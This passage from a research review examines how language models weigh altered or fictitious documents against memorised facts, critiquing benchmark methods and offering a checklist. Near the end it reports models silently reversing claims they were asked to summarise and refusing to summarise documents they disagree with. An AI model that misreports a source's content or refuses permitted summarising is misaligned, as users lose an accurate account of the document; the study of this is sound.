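| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8 | 87.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1 | 86.3 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.3 | 76.9 | 6.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | 8.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | 7.8 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 15.7 points, comes from one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on questions that require inference but not arithmetic or dates. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 6.5 to 24.8 points. Overall drops were only 1.3 to 5.3 points, but even that is a large relative change for a strong model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, made 1.8 times as many errors on the fictitious documents.

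To check whether these drops came from models answering from memory, Tighidet and colleagues counted how often a wrong answer about a fictitious document matched the correct answer about the real one. On reasoning questions, they report rates of only 1.0% to 3.2%.

One document describes the country of Velanthor, which was liberated in 1938 and formed its current government in 1949. When asked how many years separate the two events, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9 instead of 11. Velanthor evidently stands in for France, which was liberated in 1944 and founded its Fifth Republic in 1958, so a model repeating the old answer would have said 14.

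Tighidet and colleagues tested whether models rarely give old answers because an invented name like Velanthor doesn't bring France to mind. They kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. In the four models they tried, the rate of old answers was still only 2.0% to 3.2%.

However, the reported rates may be too low. The appendix describes an average over all questions that counts a question as zero if the model never got it wrong, and the main results appear to use the same calculation. This lowers the rate most for models that make few errors. But each question had only ten fictitious versions, which puts an upper limit on the true rate. At most about 19% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong answers on these reasoning questions could have been the old answer, and the limit is lower for the other eight models, so repeating the old fact is still not the usual error.

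A drop in accuracy on altered text is therefore not, by itself, evidence of recall, because unfamiliar names may be harder to reason about. Familiar names bring background knowledge, such as who was allied with whom or which country a city is in, that can help a model follow a text even if it doesn't remember the answer.

Other results complicate this explanation. On reasoning questions whose answers were the same in both versions, only three of the nine models did significantly worse with the fictitious documents. If unfamiliar names made the whole text harder to follow, more models should have struggled. On a larger set of questions with unchanged answers, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct did significantly worse when only the names were replaced, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did significantly worse only when the numbers and dates changed. OLMo-3-7B-Think's performance did not drop more on documents whose names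 appeared more often in the training data.

Memory may also have helped with the real documents without interfering with the fictitious ones. Suppose a model misreads a passage about France but answers correctly because it remembers the dates. If it makes the same mistake with Velanthor, it has no memory to correct it, so accuracy falls even though the old answer never appears. The low rate of old answers shows that memory rarely overrode the fictitious documents, but not that the model relied only on the text when the document was real.

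More reasoning did not remove the gap. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was 3.1 points with low reasoning and 4.4 points with medium or high reasoning, though the differences between these gaps were not statistically significant.

### Replacing only some of the facts

A partly fictitious document can combine both problems, because some names are unfamiliar while others are real but appear with false facts. Tighidet and colleagues tested seven models on documents in which they varied the share of names and values replaced. Accuracy was usually lowest with 50% to 80% replaced, then rose slightly when all were replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% on the real documents to 91.9% with 80% replaced, then rose to 92.3% with all replaced.

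Contradictions between familiar names and new facts could explain the dip, since a fully fictitious document has no familiar names. But scores recovered by less than one point in every model, and the researchers do not claim that the recovery is statistically significant. If it is real, contradiction lowered scores only slightly beyond the loss that remained when everything was invented. This may be because the questions came with a clear instruction to use only the document.

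### Removing facts from the model

Another way to rule out memory as the source of a model's answers is to train a model that has few facts to remember. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained small models on text in which software had replaced the names of people, places, organizations and other things with labels. Each label consists of the type of thing and an arbitrary code, and a name keeps the same label throughout a document. The model can learn how sentences about people work, but not, for example, where Barack Obama was born.

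For comparison, they trained an ordinary model on the original text. These are the accuracies, in percent, for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. LAMA is a test of simple facts, and SQuAD is the reading test described earlier.

| Test and training text | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, ordinary text | 33.8 | 38.9 |
| LAMA, names removed | 3.7 | 45.6 |
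| SQuAD, ordinary text | 27.5 | 49.8 |
| SQuAD, names removed | 1.9 | 56.7 |

The model trained without names could answer almost nothing from memory, yet it did better than the ordinary model when both had the document. On SQuAD, it scored 56.7 points with the document, and at least 54.8 of those came from questions it got wrong without it. The ordinary model scored 49.8 points with the document, but as few as 22.3 may have come from such questions, so a correct answer from it is much weaker evidence that it read the text.

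It is less clear that forgetting facts made the model a better reader. Cohen and colleagues also replaced the names with labels during testing. The labels mark every name in a passage as a person or a place, which could make the answer easier to find. When they restored the real names on a fact-checking test, the score fell from 93.8% to 89.6%, but they do not report the same check for LAMA or SQuAD.

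One of their controls, training on text with randomly swapped names, should also prevent a model from learning true facts, but it improved results only marginally. The labels may therefore account for part of the gain, although the random names may also have made the training text less coherent.

The method is also hard to apply to a model that already knows facts. Further training on the labelled text reduced an ordinary model's average accuracy without documents only from 34.1% to 28.5%, whereas a model trained on such text from the start scored 2.9%. Some knowledge could still get through the labelling, because the software missed 10% to 13% of names and left numbers and dates in place.

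### When the model already has an answer

Success on invented facts shows that a model can read a document when it has no other source for the answer, but not that it reads when it already has an answer, as it usually does with agreeing documents. Gu and colleagues similarly argue that success on tests using only invented material does not show how much a model normally relies on what it learned in training.

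In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct comparison. They developed CLIK, a system that converts a document into a small set of changes to a model's weights, so that the model can answer questions without the document in its prompt. To check that the answers came from the document, they made two copies of a passage, replaced the same fact in each with a different made-up name, date or number, and asked the same question about both.

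A model can't recall either invented value from memory, and it can't get both right if it ignores the document. This improves on ordinary entity substitution, where one of the two documents supports the answer the model may remember. But the rest of the passage is real, so an invented date can still contradict a date the model knows.

Zhong and colleagues also tested passages about fictional people and places, and passages that contradicted a well-known fact, such as the location of a famous landmark. The percentages below are for the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with no document, with the document in its prompt, and with the document converted by CLIK.

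| Test | No document | Document in the prompt | CLIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the made-up value in its own copy | 0.4 | 93.8 | 72.5 |
| Right on both copies | 0.0 | 88.6 | 56.3 |
| Right about fictional people and places | 1.3 | 91.4 | 67.4 |
| Follows a document that contradicts a known fact | 0.0 | 84.7 | 56.1 |
| Gives the known fact instead | 100.0 | 11.9 | 32.4 |

With the document in its prompt, the model was right about 91.4% of the fictional facts but followed only 84.7% of the documents that contradicted something it had learned in training. The two sets used different passages, so some of this gap may come from a difference in difficulty, the same problem that Tighidet and colleagues found in CofCA.

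When the document contradicted a known fact and the model failed to follow the document, it gave the known fact more than three quarters of the time. Unlike the questions in MemoReason, these questions all concerned facts that the model had already shown it could recall. A test with only fictional people and places would have missed these errors, because the model would have had no known fact to give instead.

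## What can go wrong when contexts are altered?

Altering a document can show whether a model's answer depends on the text, but only if the edit removes the old answer, the model already knew that answer, and minor features of the prompt don't decide the outcome. The effect on the result depends on which condition fails.

| Error | Example | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover support | One sentence still names the old answer | The model seems to ignore the document |
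| Absurd replacement | A song title replaces a football team | The model seems to ignore the document |
| Detectable edit | An unlikely name stands out in a fluent passage | The model can pass by noticing the edit |
| False conflict | The model never knew who wrote the book | The model seems to follow the document closely |
| Unstable prompt | The question begins with "Of course" | The result can move either way |
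| Unrepresentative documents | One false sentence stands in for a page of search results | The result may not hold in ordinary use |

### Old answers left in the text

*Faithfulness-QA* built 99,094 edited passages by replacing a name wherever that exact string appeared, without updating pronouns or abbreviations. In a passage about Lourdes, the Virgin Mary appears in 1858 to "Kiyomori" instead of Saint Bernadette Soubirous, but any later "she" or "Bernadette" would still refer to the saint. The automatic check of 200 passages described earlier compared only strings and lengths, so it could not have detected a mismatched pronoun.

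All 200 passages also came from the half of the data based on SQuAD, and the other half contains a more serious example. One question asks which island group uses the rufiyaa. The new answer is Sri Lanka, but the edited passage as printed still says that the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives. If a model copied "the Maldives" from the passage, the test would count the answer as coming from memory. The mistake may be only in the paper's table, but none of the six filters used to build the data checks that the old answer is gone.

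Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, measured how much leftover support matters. They used Fusion-in-Decoder, a model built on T5 that reads many retrieved passages at once, and gave it 100 passages for each question. About 17 of these mentioned the answer. They took questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced the answer everywhere except in the few passages to which the model paid most attention. These are the results in percent:

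| Passages left unedited | Gives the old answer | Gives the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 65 |
| 1 | 41 | 33 |
| 3 | 69 | 12 |
| 5 | 79 | 6 |

With a single influential passage left unedited, the model gave the old answer more often than the new one. When a random half of the passages that mentioned the answer were edited, the model gave the old answer 52% of the time and the new one 25%. Both answers then had about equal support in the text, so this preference probably came from memory, although other details in the edited passages may also have favored the old answer.

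A model can also keep an old answer by copying carelessly from the passage. Chen and colleagues changed sentences such as "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" so that they no longer answered the question "When did the team last win its division?" When they gave the model one passage and changed every sentence containing the answer, it still gave the old answer 75% of the time after "won" became "did not win", and 91% of the time after a change to the future tense. The date was still in the passage, so these errors don't show that the model remembered it.

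To prevent leftover support, an editor has to find every statement that depends on the changed fact, as in Xu and colleagues' procedure, described earlier. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026), which edits medical case records, therefore allows several edits to one record. If a finding appears twice, the editor changes both mentions, and it also changes any other statement that would contradict the new version.

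### Replacements that make no sense

A replacement of the right type can still be absurd. In *Faithfulness-QA*, a program replaced "Chicago" with "Amritsar" throughout a passage, so the actor David Soul was born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and the passage mentions the "Amritsar White Sox". Chen and colleagues found a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving with "Heartbreak Hotel" as the new answer. In such cases, a model may have read the passage but kept its old answer because the passage was implausible.

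The researchers tested whether the results would change if they replaced the answers with sensible alternatives, which were correct under another reading of the question or at another time, instead of random names. On 448 ambiguous questions, this made almost no difference. When the answer was replaced in every passage, the model gave the new answer 63% of the time if it was sensible and 65% if it was random. On questions whose answers change over time, the figures were 58% and 40%, but with only about 50 questions in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

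On the time-dependent questions, the model also kept the old answer more often when the replacement was sensible, 15% of the time compared with 5% when it was not. Chen and colleagues suspected this was because the answers to most of these questions had appeared in the model's training data, so they looked separately at questions whose answers had not. With half the passages edited, sensible replacements now seemed to reduce reliance on the old answer. But only three time-dependent questions remained in this group, and with every passage edited, the small difference on the ambiguous questions was reversed.

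So this experiment provides little evidence that an absurd name by itself makes a model reject a passage. Xie and colleagues found a much larger effect, but they rewrote whole passages. Absurd names are still worth avoiding because they make it harder to tell why a model kept its answer. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which edits documents to find omissions in summaries, requires each replacement to change the statement's meaning, keep the same type and grammatical form, and remain plausible in context.

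### Edits that a model can detect

Even a careful edit can leave signs that the text was changed. Suppose one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, so that together they show where the film's director was born. Changing the director's name in only the second passage breaks the connection and makes the evidence insufficient. A system that judges whether evidence is sufficient should therefore score the original pair higher.

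Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, scored well on such a test without following the connection. They used a language model to rate how probable each passage's wording was, one passage at a time, and this ranked the original above the broken version in 99.7% of 2,214 cases. The eleven systems they evaluated on the same cases scored between 73% and almost 100%, but a high score could come from noticing an unexpected name.

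As a control, the name was changed in both passages, which keeps the connection between them intact. On another set of questions, the systems trained to recognize broken evidence still ranked the unedited version above this one in 81% to 94% of cases. Both versions were complete, so the systems had learned to respond to the edit itself.

The amount of editing can also affect the result. When the control had two edited passages and the broken version had one, a simple system ranked the intact control higher in only 30% of cases. This rose to 68% when Han and colleagues edited two passages in both versions. They had 122 cases, many of which shared documents, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

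Making a valid control was difficult. An automatic check rejected 125 of 463 candidates because changing both names also changed the words a passage shared with the question. Among 6,944 candidates for the training data, another check found 172 in which a different passage still mentioned the old name and restored the connection.

These systems judged evidence instead of answering questions, but a similar problem could affect ordinary tests with altered documents. A model might abstain or change its answer because a passage looks odd, without understanding the new fact. The paraphrases described earlier control for changes in wording but not for an unexpected name. A closer control would change a different name in the same passage, one that doesn't affect the answer.

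### Conflicts with facts the model never knew

If a model never knew the original answer, it can follow an altered document without giving up an old answer. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 seemed to accept false book authors readily because they could not recall any of the true ones. These models may still have had some trace of the right answer. With no false statement in the prompt, every model chose the true author over a random name at least half the time, but guessing would also be right half the time, so this doesn't show that the weakest models knew anything.

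Another of their tests shows that a model can appear to follow its context while only repeating a name from it. They gave Pythia models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" or "The capital of Poland is not London", then asked for the capital. The smallest model preferred the false capital 96% of the time after the first kind of statement and 97% after the second, so it was evidently repeating the name whether or not the sentence contained "not". The largest Pythia model preferred the false capital 51% of the time after the first kind and 9% after the second.

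False conflicts can reverse a comparison between models. In this invented example, both models answer the same 100 questions correctly with the original documents, and neither keeps an old answer that it could not recall:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the original document | 100 | 100 |
| Also right with no document | 40 | 80 |
| Keeps the old answer after the edit | 20 | 24 |
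| Persistence rate on all 100 questions | 20% | 24% |
| Persistence rate on questions it can answer with no document | 50% | 30% |

Model A has the lower persistence rate overall because it can answer fewer of the questions from memory. When it can answer a question from memory, it is much more likely to keep that answer.

The same problem affects newer models when a test covers events after their training. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote passages supporting false answers to questions about dated news events. GPT-5.1 gave the false answer to 43% of questions about events before its knowledge cutoff and 92% of questions about events after it. Without a passage, no model could answer more than 10% of the questions about the later events. The two sets also differ in topic and difficulty, but a test using only the later events would have made GPT-5.1 look far more likely to follow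 a passage over what it learned in training.

Lai and Huang, like Shaier and colleagues, sort the questions separately for each model, based on its answers without a passage. *ReCon* (2026) also first questions each model without documents, and *FIDES* (2026) keeps only questions to which the model has a strong prior answer. However, a model that answers a question correctly once may still have guessed.

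### Small changes to the prompt

Even when the context really conflicts with what the model already knows, the wording of the question can affect which of the two the model appears to rely on. Fouilhé and colleagues tried five ways of asking for a country's capital after a false statement about it. When the prompt ended with "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", or the same question about another country, Qwen3-14B preferred the true capital 0% of the time. When it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the figure was 95%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 2% and 95%.

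The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of wording as 80 percentage points, but its body gives 95. The right maximum for the whole study is 95, because it comes from a comparison of all 31 models, while 80 matches a test on the Pythia family alone. The effect was much smaller in GPT-2, at 7 to 16 points.

"Of course" suggests that the answer is common knowledge, so it isn't neutral. But using only "The capital of Poland is", without the question format, also raised Qwen3-14B's preference for the true capital to 71%. Depending on which of these prompts a researcher used, they would conclude that the model almost always follows the context or that it usually relies on memory.

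Instructions about which source to trust can also change the result, although they change the task, not just its wording. Lai and Huang first told models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed if the two disagreed. A second prompt told them to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or abstain. Switching to the second prompt raised the share of false answers adopted from 34% to 87% for o4-mini and from 43% to 75% for GPT-5.1 on events from before the models' cutoffs. Interpreting these percentages therefore requires knowing which instruction the models received.

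The form of the evidence also affects how often models adopt a false claim. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the same falsehood. All 31 models gave the false answer more often, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. Qwen3-Base-8B rose from 39% to 97%. With bare sentences, the models ranged from 39% to 94%, but with full passages, 27 of the 31 reached at least 90%. A ranking based on bare sentences is therefore a poor guide to how models respond to realistic passages.

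Some of this effect could come from length. When 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells separated the false statement from the question, Pythia-2.8B's preference for the false capital rose from 29% to 93%. It was 41% when the same prose came before the false statement. In other families, the filler often reduced this preference, by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and 39 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. Coherent passages increased reliance on the context in every model, so length can't explain the whole pattern, but it could explain much of the difference in a particular model.

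Repetition also has a strong effect. Stating the falsehood twice was enough to make every Pythia model prefer it 85% to 97% of the time. A document with three edited mentions of a fact may therefore be more persuasive than a document with only one.

Post-training, the training that follows the initial stage, also had inconsistent effects. Averaged over six kinds of fact, it reduced the share of remembered answers by 13 points in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 points in the Instruct version of Ministral-3. On book authors, the share changed by about 60 points in each of the 8-billion-parameter models, but in opposite directions. Some of these shifts may reflect an unfamiliar format, because all models had to complete plain text within ten tokens, without the chat formatting that post-trained models normally get.

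Even the way a program groups questions for processing can change a result. Han and colleagues found that the scores of their language-model judges depended on which cases were in the same batch, and they could not explain the largest shift.

### Documents unlike those in ordinary use

An experiment can measure a model's response accurately but use documents the model would rarely encounter. Chen and colleagues showed this problem in an early method by Longpre and colleagues, which gave a model one passage at a time. Chen and colleagues' own version trained on one passage kept the old answer 10% of the time, while one trained and tested with 100 passages kept it 2% of the time. The 100 passages included the correct answer for 89% of questions, compared with 49% for the single passage, so training encouraged the second model more strongly to rely on its passages.

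Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) moved further towards real documents in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They collected claims that professional fact-checkers had examined and searched the web for evidence about them. Their dataset, DRUID, has 5,490 claim-evidence pairs, and people labeled whether each piece of evidence supported or refuted the claim. Half of the evidence had no clear position or was not sufficient to settle the claim, whereas artificial tests usually supply a document that settles the question.

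Conflicts with memory were also less common in DRUID, though not rare. When Llama 3.1 8B judged the claims without evidence, its answers conflicted with 58% of the supporting evidence in DRUID. The figure was 97% for CounterFact, a set of sentences made from templates. In ConflictQA, the set of generated passages from Xie and colleagues, the model's answers conflicted with 71% of the refuting evidence. Each figure covers only one kind of evidence, so none is an overall rate.

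Hagström and colleagues then measured how far the evidence moved each model's probabilities for "True", "False" and "None". If evidence changes an answer's probability from *p* to *p*′, the change counts as

(*p*′ − *p*) / (1 − *p*) if the probability rises, or (*p*′ − *p*) / *p* if it falls.

The score, which runs from −1 to 1, averages the three changes after reversing the sign for answers that the evidence should make less likely. Suppose refuting evidence moves "True" from 60% to 15%, "False" from 30% to 80% and "None" from 10% to 5%. The changes are −0.75, 0.71 and −0.50, so the score is (0.75 + 0.71 + 0.50)/3, or about 0.65.

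In the artificial sets, supporting evidence had a strong effect, while refuting evidence often moved the model the wrong way, producing negative scores. Real supporting evidence had a weaker effect, and real evidence rarely produced negative scores. The artificial tests had therefore exaggerated how much models use supporting evidence and how much they resist refuting evidence. The study covered only claim checking and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so these differences may not hold for question answering or current models.

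In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) asked models questions without documents, kept the questions the models got wrong, and then supplied real passages containing the right answers, so they needed no false documents. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla had contracted malaria in 1873, but the correct answer in the passage was cholera.

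Across six sets of questions, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B kept their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases when given conflicting documents. Kortukov and colleagues concluded that models' tendency to ignore such documents was not a significant practical problem. But Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B still gave a different wrong answer about a fifth of the time. The models may also have kept few wrong answers partly because of the choice of questions, since a wrong answer is often a weak guess that a model gives up easily. Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, mostly contradicted answers that their models had learned well.

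Having a wrong answer in the document raised the chance that a model would keep it by 1 to 11 points. For example, a model that had guessed Beyoncé kept that answer after reading that Coldplay headlined a Super Bowl halftime show with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. Adding the wrong answer after the words "Unrelated text" also raised the rate at which Llama2-7B kept it on SQuAD, from 0.4% to 12.0%. Standard entity substitution can't reveal this weakness because it removes the old answer from the text. Real documents often mention both the old and new answers, such as when an article names a new chief executive and the previous one.

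Newer tests address only some of these problems. Lai and Huang use questions about real events and can add new ones, but a language model wrote their passages. Each prompt also contains only one passage, with no source. Walters and colleagues used real Wikipedia pages in 2026, but their prompts also stated the footballer's old club, so the errors described earlier may be another case of a model keeping an old answer because it appears in the context. Kortukov and colleagues' optimistic conclusion may therefore not apply when a user's question contains the mistake.

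The share of conflicting documents in a test matters when researchers use it to choose a method. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, examined context-aware decoding, a method designed for conflicts that amplifies a document's effect on a model's word probabilities. With ordinary documents, some agreeing with the model and some not, it lowered FLAN-T5-3B's accuracy from 46.0% to 38.9%, though it raised OPT-6.7B's by 9.4 points. A test containing only conflicts would not have shown the harm from using the method on agreeing documents.

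### A checklist for altered documents

1. **Leftover support:** Read the edited document for any remaining support for the old answer, including pronouns, abbreviations and facts that depend on it.
2. **Absurd replacements:** Choose a new answer that could plausibly be true and fits the rest of the passage.
3. **Detectable edits:** Include a control with the same amount of editing that leaves the answer unchanged.
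4. **False conflicts:** Ask each model every question without a document, preferably more than once, and report known and unknown questions separately.
5. **Unstable prompts:** Use several wordings and report the range of results. Keep the length, position and number of mentions the same across conditions.
6. **Unrepresentative documents:** Repeat the test with real retrieved documents, including some that agree with the model, some that don't settle the question and some that mention both answers.

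## Should a model follow a document it has reason to doubt?

Even after a careful edit, whoever scores the test has to decide which answer counts as correct, because the altered document supports something false and the model may have good reason to doubt it. Two benchmarks use opposite rules for this, so a reply that passes one can fail the other.

### One reply, two scores

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) count following a false document as success. They took about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren, picked a wrong option for each, and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs of invented evidence for it. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water. The invented passage describes iron-like compounds in wood and early shipbuilders who used magnetized timber, and the answer marked correct is that wood is magnetic.

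GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly with no passage. With the false passages, it chose the expected answer only 47.5% of the time, compared with 95% for people on a sample of the questions. Only 68.9% of the passages contained the exact wording of the new answer, but a large gap remained when Ming and colleagues kept only those.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, count following a false document as an error. They wrote nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. Each model first answered without a document, then with either the original text or an altered version. The model should keep its own answer when only that is right, and switch when only the document is right. These are the results in percent:

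| Model | Follows a wrong document | Keeps its own right answer | Follows a right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 |

The last column matters because a model that ignored all documents would never follow a wrong one. Claude Opus followed wrong documents about half as often as GPT-4o, but it followed correct ones just as often.

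Wu and colleagues altered documents by multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving dates by up to 100 years. They changed names in three degrees, so that Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. Models adopted the altered value less often the further it was from the original and the more confident they were in their own answer. For every 10-point rise in the probability of a model's own answer, the adoption rate fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject and model.

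All these models are now old, but GPT-5.1 also gave the false answer to many of Lai and Huang's questions. Their answer key keeps the true answer, as ClashEval's does, so those replies count as errors, though they would count as correct under FaithEval's rule.

### What the user wants to know

Suppose a drug leaflet misprints the maximum dose of 30 mg as 300 mg. An editor who asks what the leaflet says needs the answer 300 mg, because a silent correction would hide the mistake, but a patient who asks how much is safe to take needs the answer 30 mg.

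Much ordinary work, like the editor's, requires following the document. Lawyers ask what a contract says, whether or not its terms are sensible. A program that extracts symptoms from clinical notes should record what the patient reported, even if it conflicts with medical knowledge. It is also right to follow a document when it is newer than the model, as in the earlier World Cup example, because a claim that conflicts with what the model learned is then a correction.

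The argument for resisting a document is that documents are often wrong, and people sometimes plant them to mislead. Wu and colleagues mention Google's AI summaries that told people to eat rocks or put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found mistaken or satirical pages. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, collected up to ten Google results for each of about 1,500 questions with a single factual answer. For roughly a quarter of the questions, the results supported more than one answer, so a model that believed every page would contradict itself.

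If the user wants the truth, the best choice depends on how reliable each source is. Let *m* be the chance that the model's own answer is right and *d* the chance that the document is right. If the two disagree, their errors are independent and one of them is right, the odds in favor of the document are

*d*(1 − *m*) / [*m*(1 − *d*)].

A model that is right 90% of the time should follow documents that are right 95% of the time, because when the two disagree, the document is correct in 68% of cases. If the documents are right only 80% of the time, they are correct in just 31% of disagreements, and the model should keep its own answer. The model's accuracy on recent events may be close to zero, so it should follow even a mediocre document about them.

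These odds also justify some of the behavior in ClashEval. A dose ten times the usual one is more likely to be a misprint than one 20% above it, so a sensible reader would trust it less. But a model given one unsourced passage has little else to judge it by. When Liu and colleagues asked people how they chose between conflicting search results, they most often said they picked the answer that more pages supported. They also considered the source and their own common sense.

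A method can even get the best score on ClashEval by ignoring the documents. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested several methods on it with Llama-3.1-8B, scoring each by its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. GenRead, which never reads the supplied document, scored best overall because 89% of the documents were false. It was right 14.3% of the time, wrong 23.8% of the time, and abstained on the rest. An ordinary model given the document scored 75.3 when the document was accurate and −55.0 when it was false, while GenRead scored about −9 in both cases. At those scores, reading the document is better unless about 65% or more of documents are false, which is probably rare outside a test.

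### Separating reading from trust

The wording of the instruction settles many of these cases. The right answer to "According to the leaflet, what is the maximum dose?" is 300 mg, while the right answer to "How much can I safely take?" is 30 mg. FaithEval tells models to use only the information in the context, so "wood is magnetic" is the right reply to a question that otherwise seems to be about real wood. ClashEval's main prompt follows templates from popular retrieval software. ClashEval also tested a strict prompt that required literal adherence to the document and a loose one that encouraged reasonable judgment, and GPT-4 followed the document less often with the loose one. A model that follows a false document under the strict prompt is arguably obeying its instructions rather than making a mistake.

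Evaluations that reuse FaithEval differ on whether to include its false-science questions. *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety tests, includes them and requires models to adhere to the context even when it is flawed. *Thomson* (2026), which evaluates a model for legal work, uses only FaithEval's other two parts, where the right reply is that the context lacks the answer or that the documents contradict each other. A model can give either reply without accepting a false claim.

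If the instruction doesn't make clear whether to follow the document, a single score combines the model's ability to find the document's answer with its tendency to give that answer once found. Suppose a model finds the answer in a share *r* of cases and gives it in a share *t* of those cases. It then follows the document in a share *r* × *t* of all cases. A model with *r* = 0.96 and *t* = 0.50 scores 48%, and so does a model with *r* = 0.50 and *t* = 0.96. The first model finds nearly every answer but rejects half of those it finds, while the second fails to find half the answers.

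Other results from FaithEval suggest that GPT-4o was closer to the first kind. When told to reply "conflict" if two passages supported different answers, it did so 93.2% of the time, which requires finding both answers. When given only one passage from that part of the test, most models also did about as well on the altered passages as on the originals. Command R, for example, scored 88% on the altered passages and 81% on the originals. Those passages concerned details such as the name of a tiger in a novel, which a model has less reason to doubt than a claim that wood is magnetic.

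*MWE-ECL* (2026) tests separately, on the same items, whether a model can retrieve a fact from its context and whether that fact overrides the answer the model would otherwise prefer. One of its scores, the rate of override among items where retrieval succeeded, corresponds to *t*.

### When a model keeps its answer

It is a mistake to conclude that a model did not read a document just because it kept its old answer. The model may have found the new claim and rejected it. Some replies make this clear, as in these invented responses to the passage about magnetic wood:

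| Reply | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The passage says wood is magnetic, but branches float because wood is buoyant. | The model found the claim and rejected it |
| This passage seems to be satire. | The model probably noticed that the content was implausible |
| I can't help with this passage. | Something in the text led to a refusal, but not necessarily this claim |
| Wood is buoyant. | The model may or may not have read the passage |
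| The passage says wood is buoyant. | The model misread the passage or replaced its claim |

The first reply is the most informative and the most useful to someone who doesn't know whether the document is reliable. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) argue in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* that models should report such conflicts and let users choose. They asked GPT-3.5 for one answer from the context and another from its own knowledge. With a plain prompt, both answers were right only 3.1% of the time, because the model usually gave just one. A prompt that carefully separated the two sources raised this to 56.9%. The model is old, but the method is still useful because it tests whether a model read the document without requiring the model to endorse it.

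A model should also be able to summarize a document without trusting it, since a summary only has to report what the document says. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) with 940 pairs of short documents. Both documents in a pair used the same template, but one made a claim that models accept and the other contradicted that claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized 99.0% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of the others. The gap was 7.2 percentage points for Llama-3.1 8B and 26.1 for Llama-3.1 70B.

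An inability to read probably does not explain these gaps, because the models summarized nearly identical documents well when they agreed with the claim. But many of the opposing documents contained medical misinformation or social prejudice, so a model may have refused to repeat them because it judged them harmful rather than false. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how a model treats a harmless error, such as a misprinted date.

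Models also differed in how openly they departed from the source. On the opposing documents about health, science and social bias, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim 1.3% of the time, while Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed it 46.9% of the time. Gemma-3 27B added a separate disclaimer to a faithful summary in 24.4% of cases, a response that Zahraei and colleagues count as acceptable.

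Before direct preference optimization, a stage of training that teaches a model to prefer one of two responses, an earlier version of Tulu-3 faithfully summarized 90.9% of the same documents and reversed only 6.2%. It could evidently read them, so the later training probably changed what the model reports, even though a silent reversal looks just like a failure to read.

Models showed more of their doubt when asked to reason before summarizing. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarized only 10.3% of the opposing documents faithfully, often treating them as parody or thought experiments. It also began to doubt true claims, and its faithfulness on documents it agreed with fell to 42.4%.

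Researchers can get evidence that a model read a document from its answers alone if they vary the altered value. A model that ignored the document would keep its original answer equally often whether the new name was Rob Greene or Blob Lawnface. The models in ClashEval kept theirs more often for some altered values than for others, so at least some of their answers depended on the altered value, even though they often rejected it.

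A separate question about the document can provide similar evidence. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models received documents on both sides of yes-or-no questions. They detected the disagreement about 90% of the time and correctly identified each document's side about 76% of the time, which their final answers alone would not have shown.

### When a model gives the new answer

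The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model understood a document because it gave the altered answer. As earlier sections showed, the model may have just copied the only name in the document of the right type.

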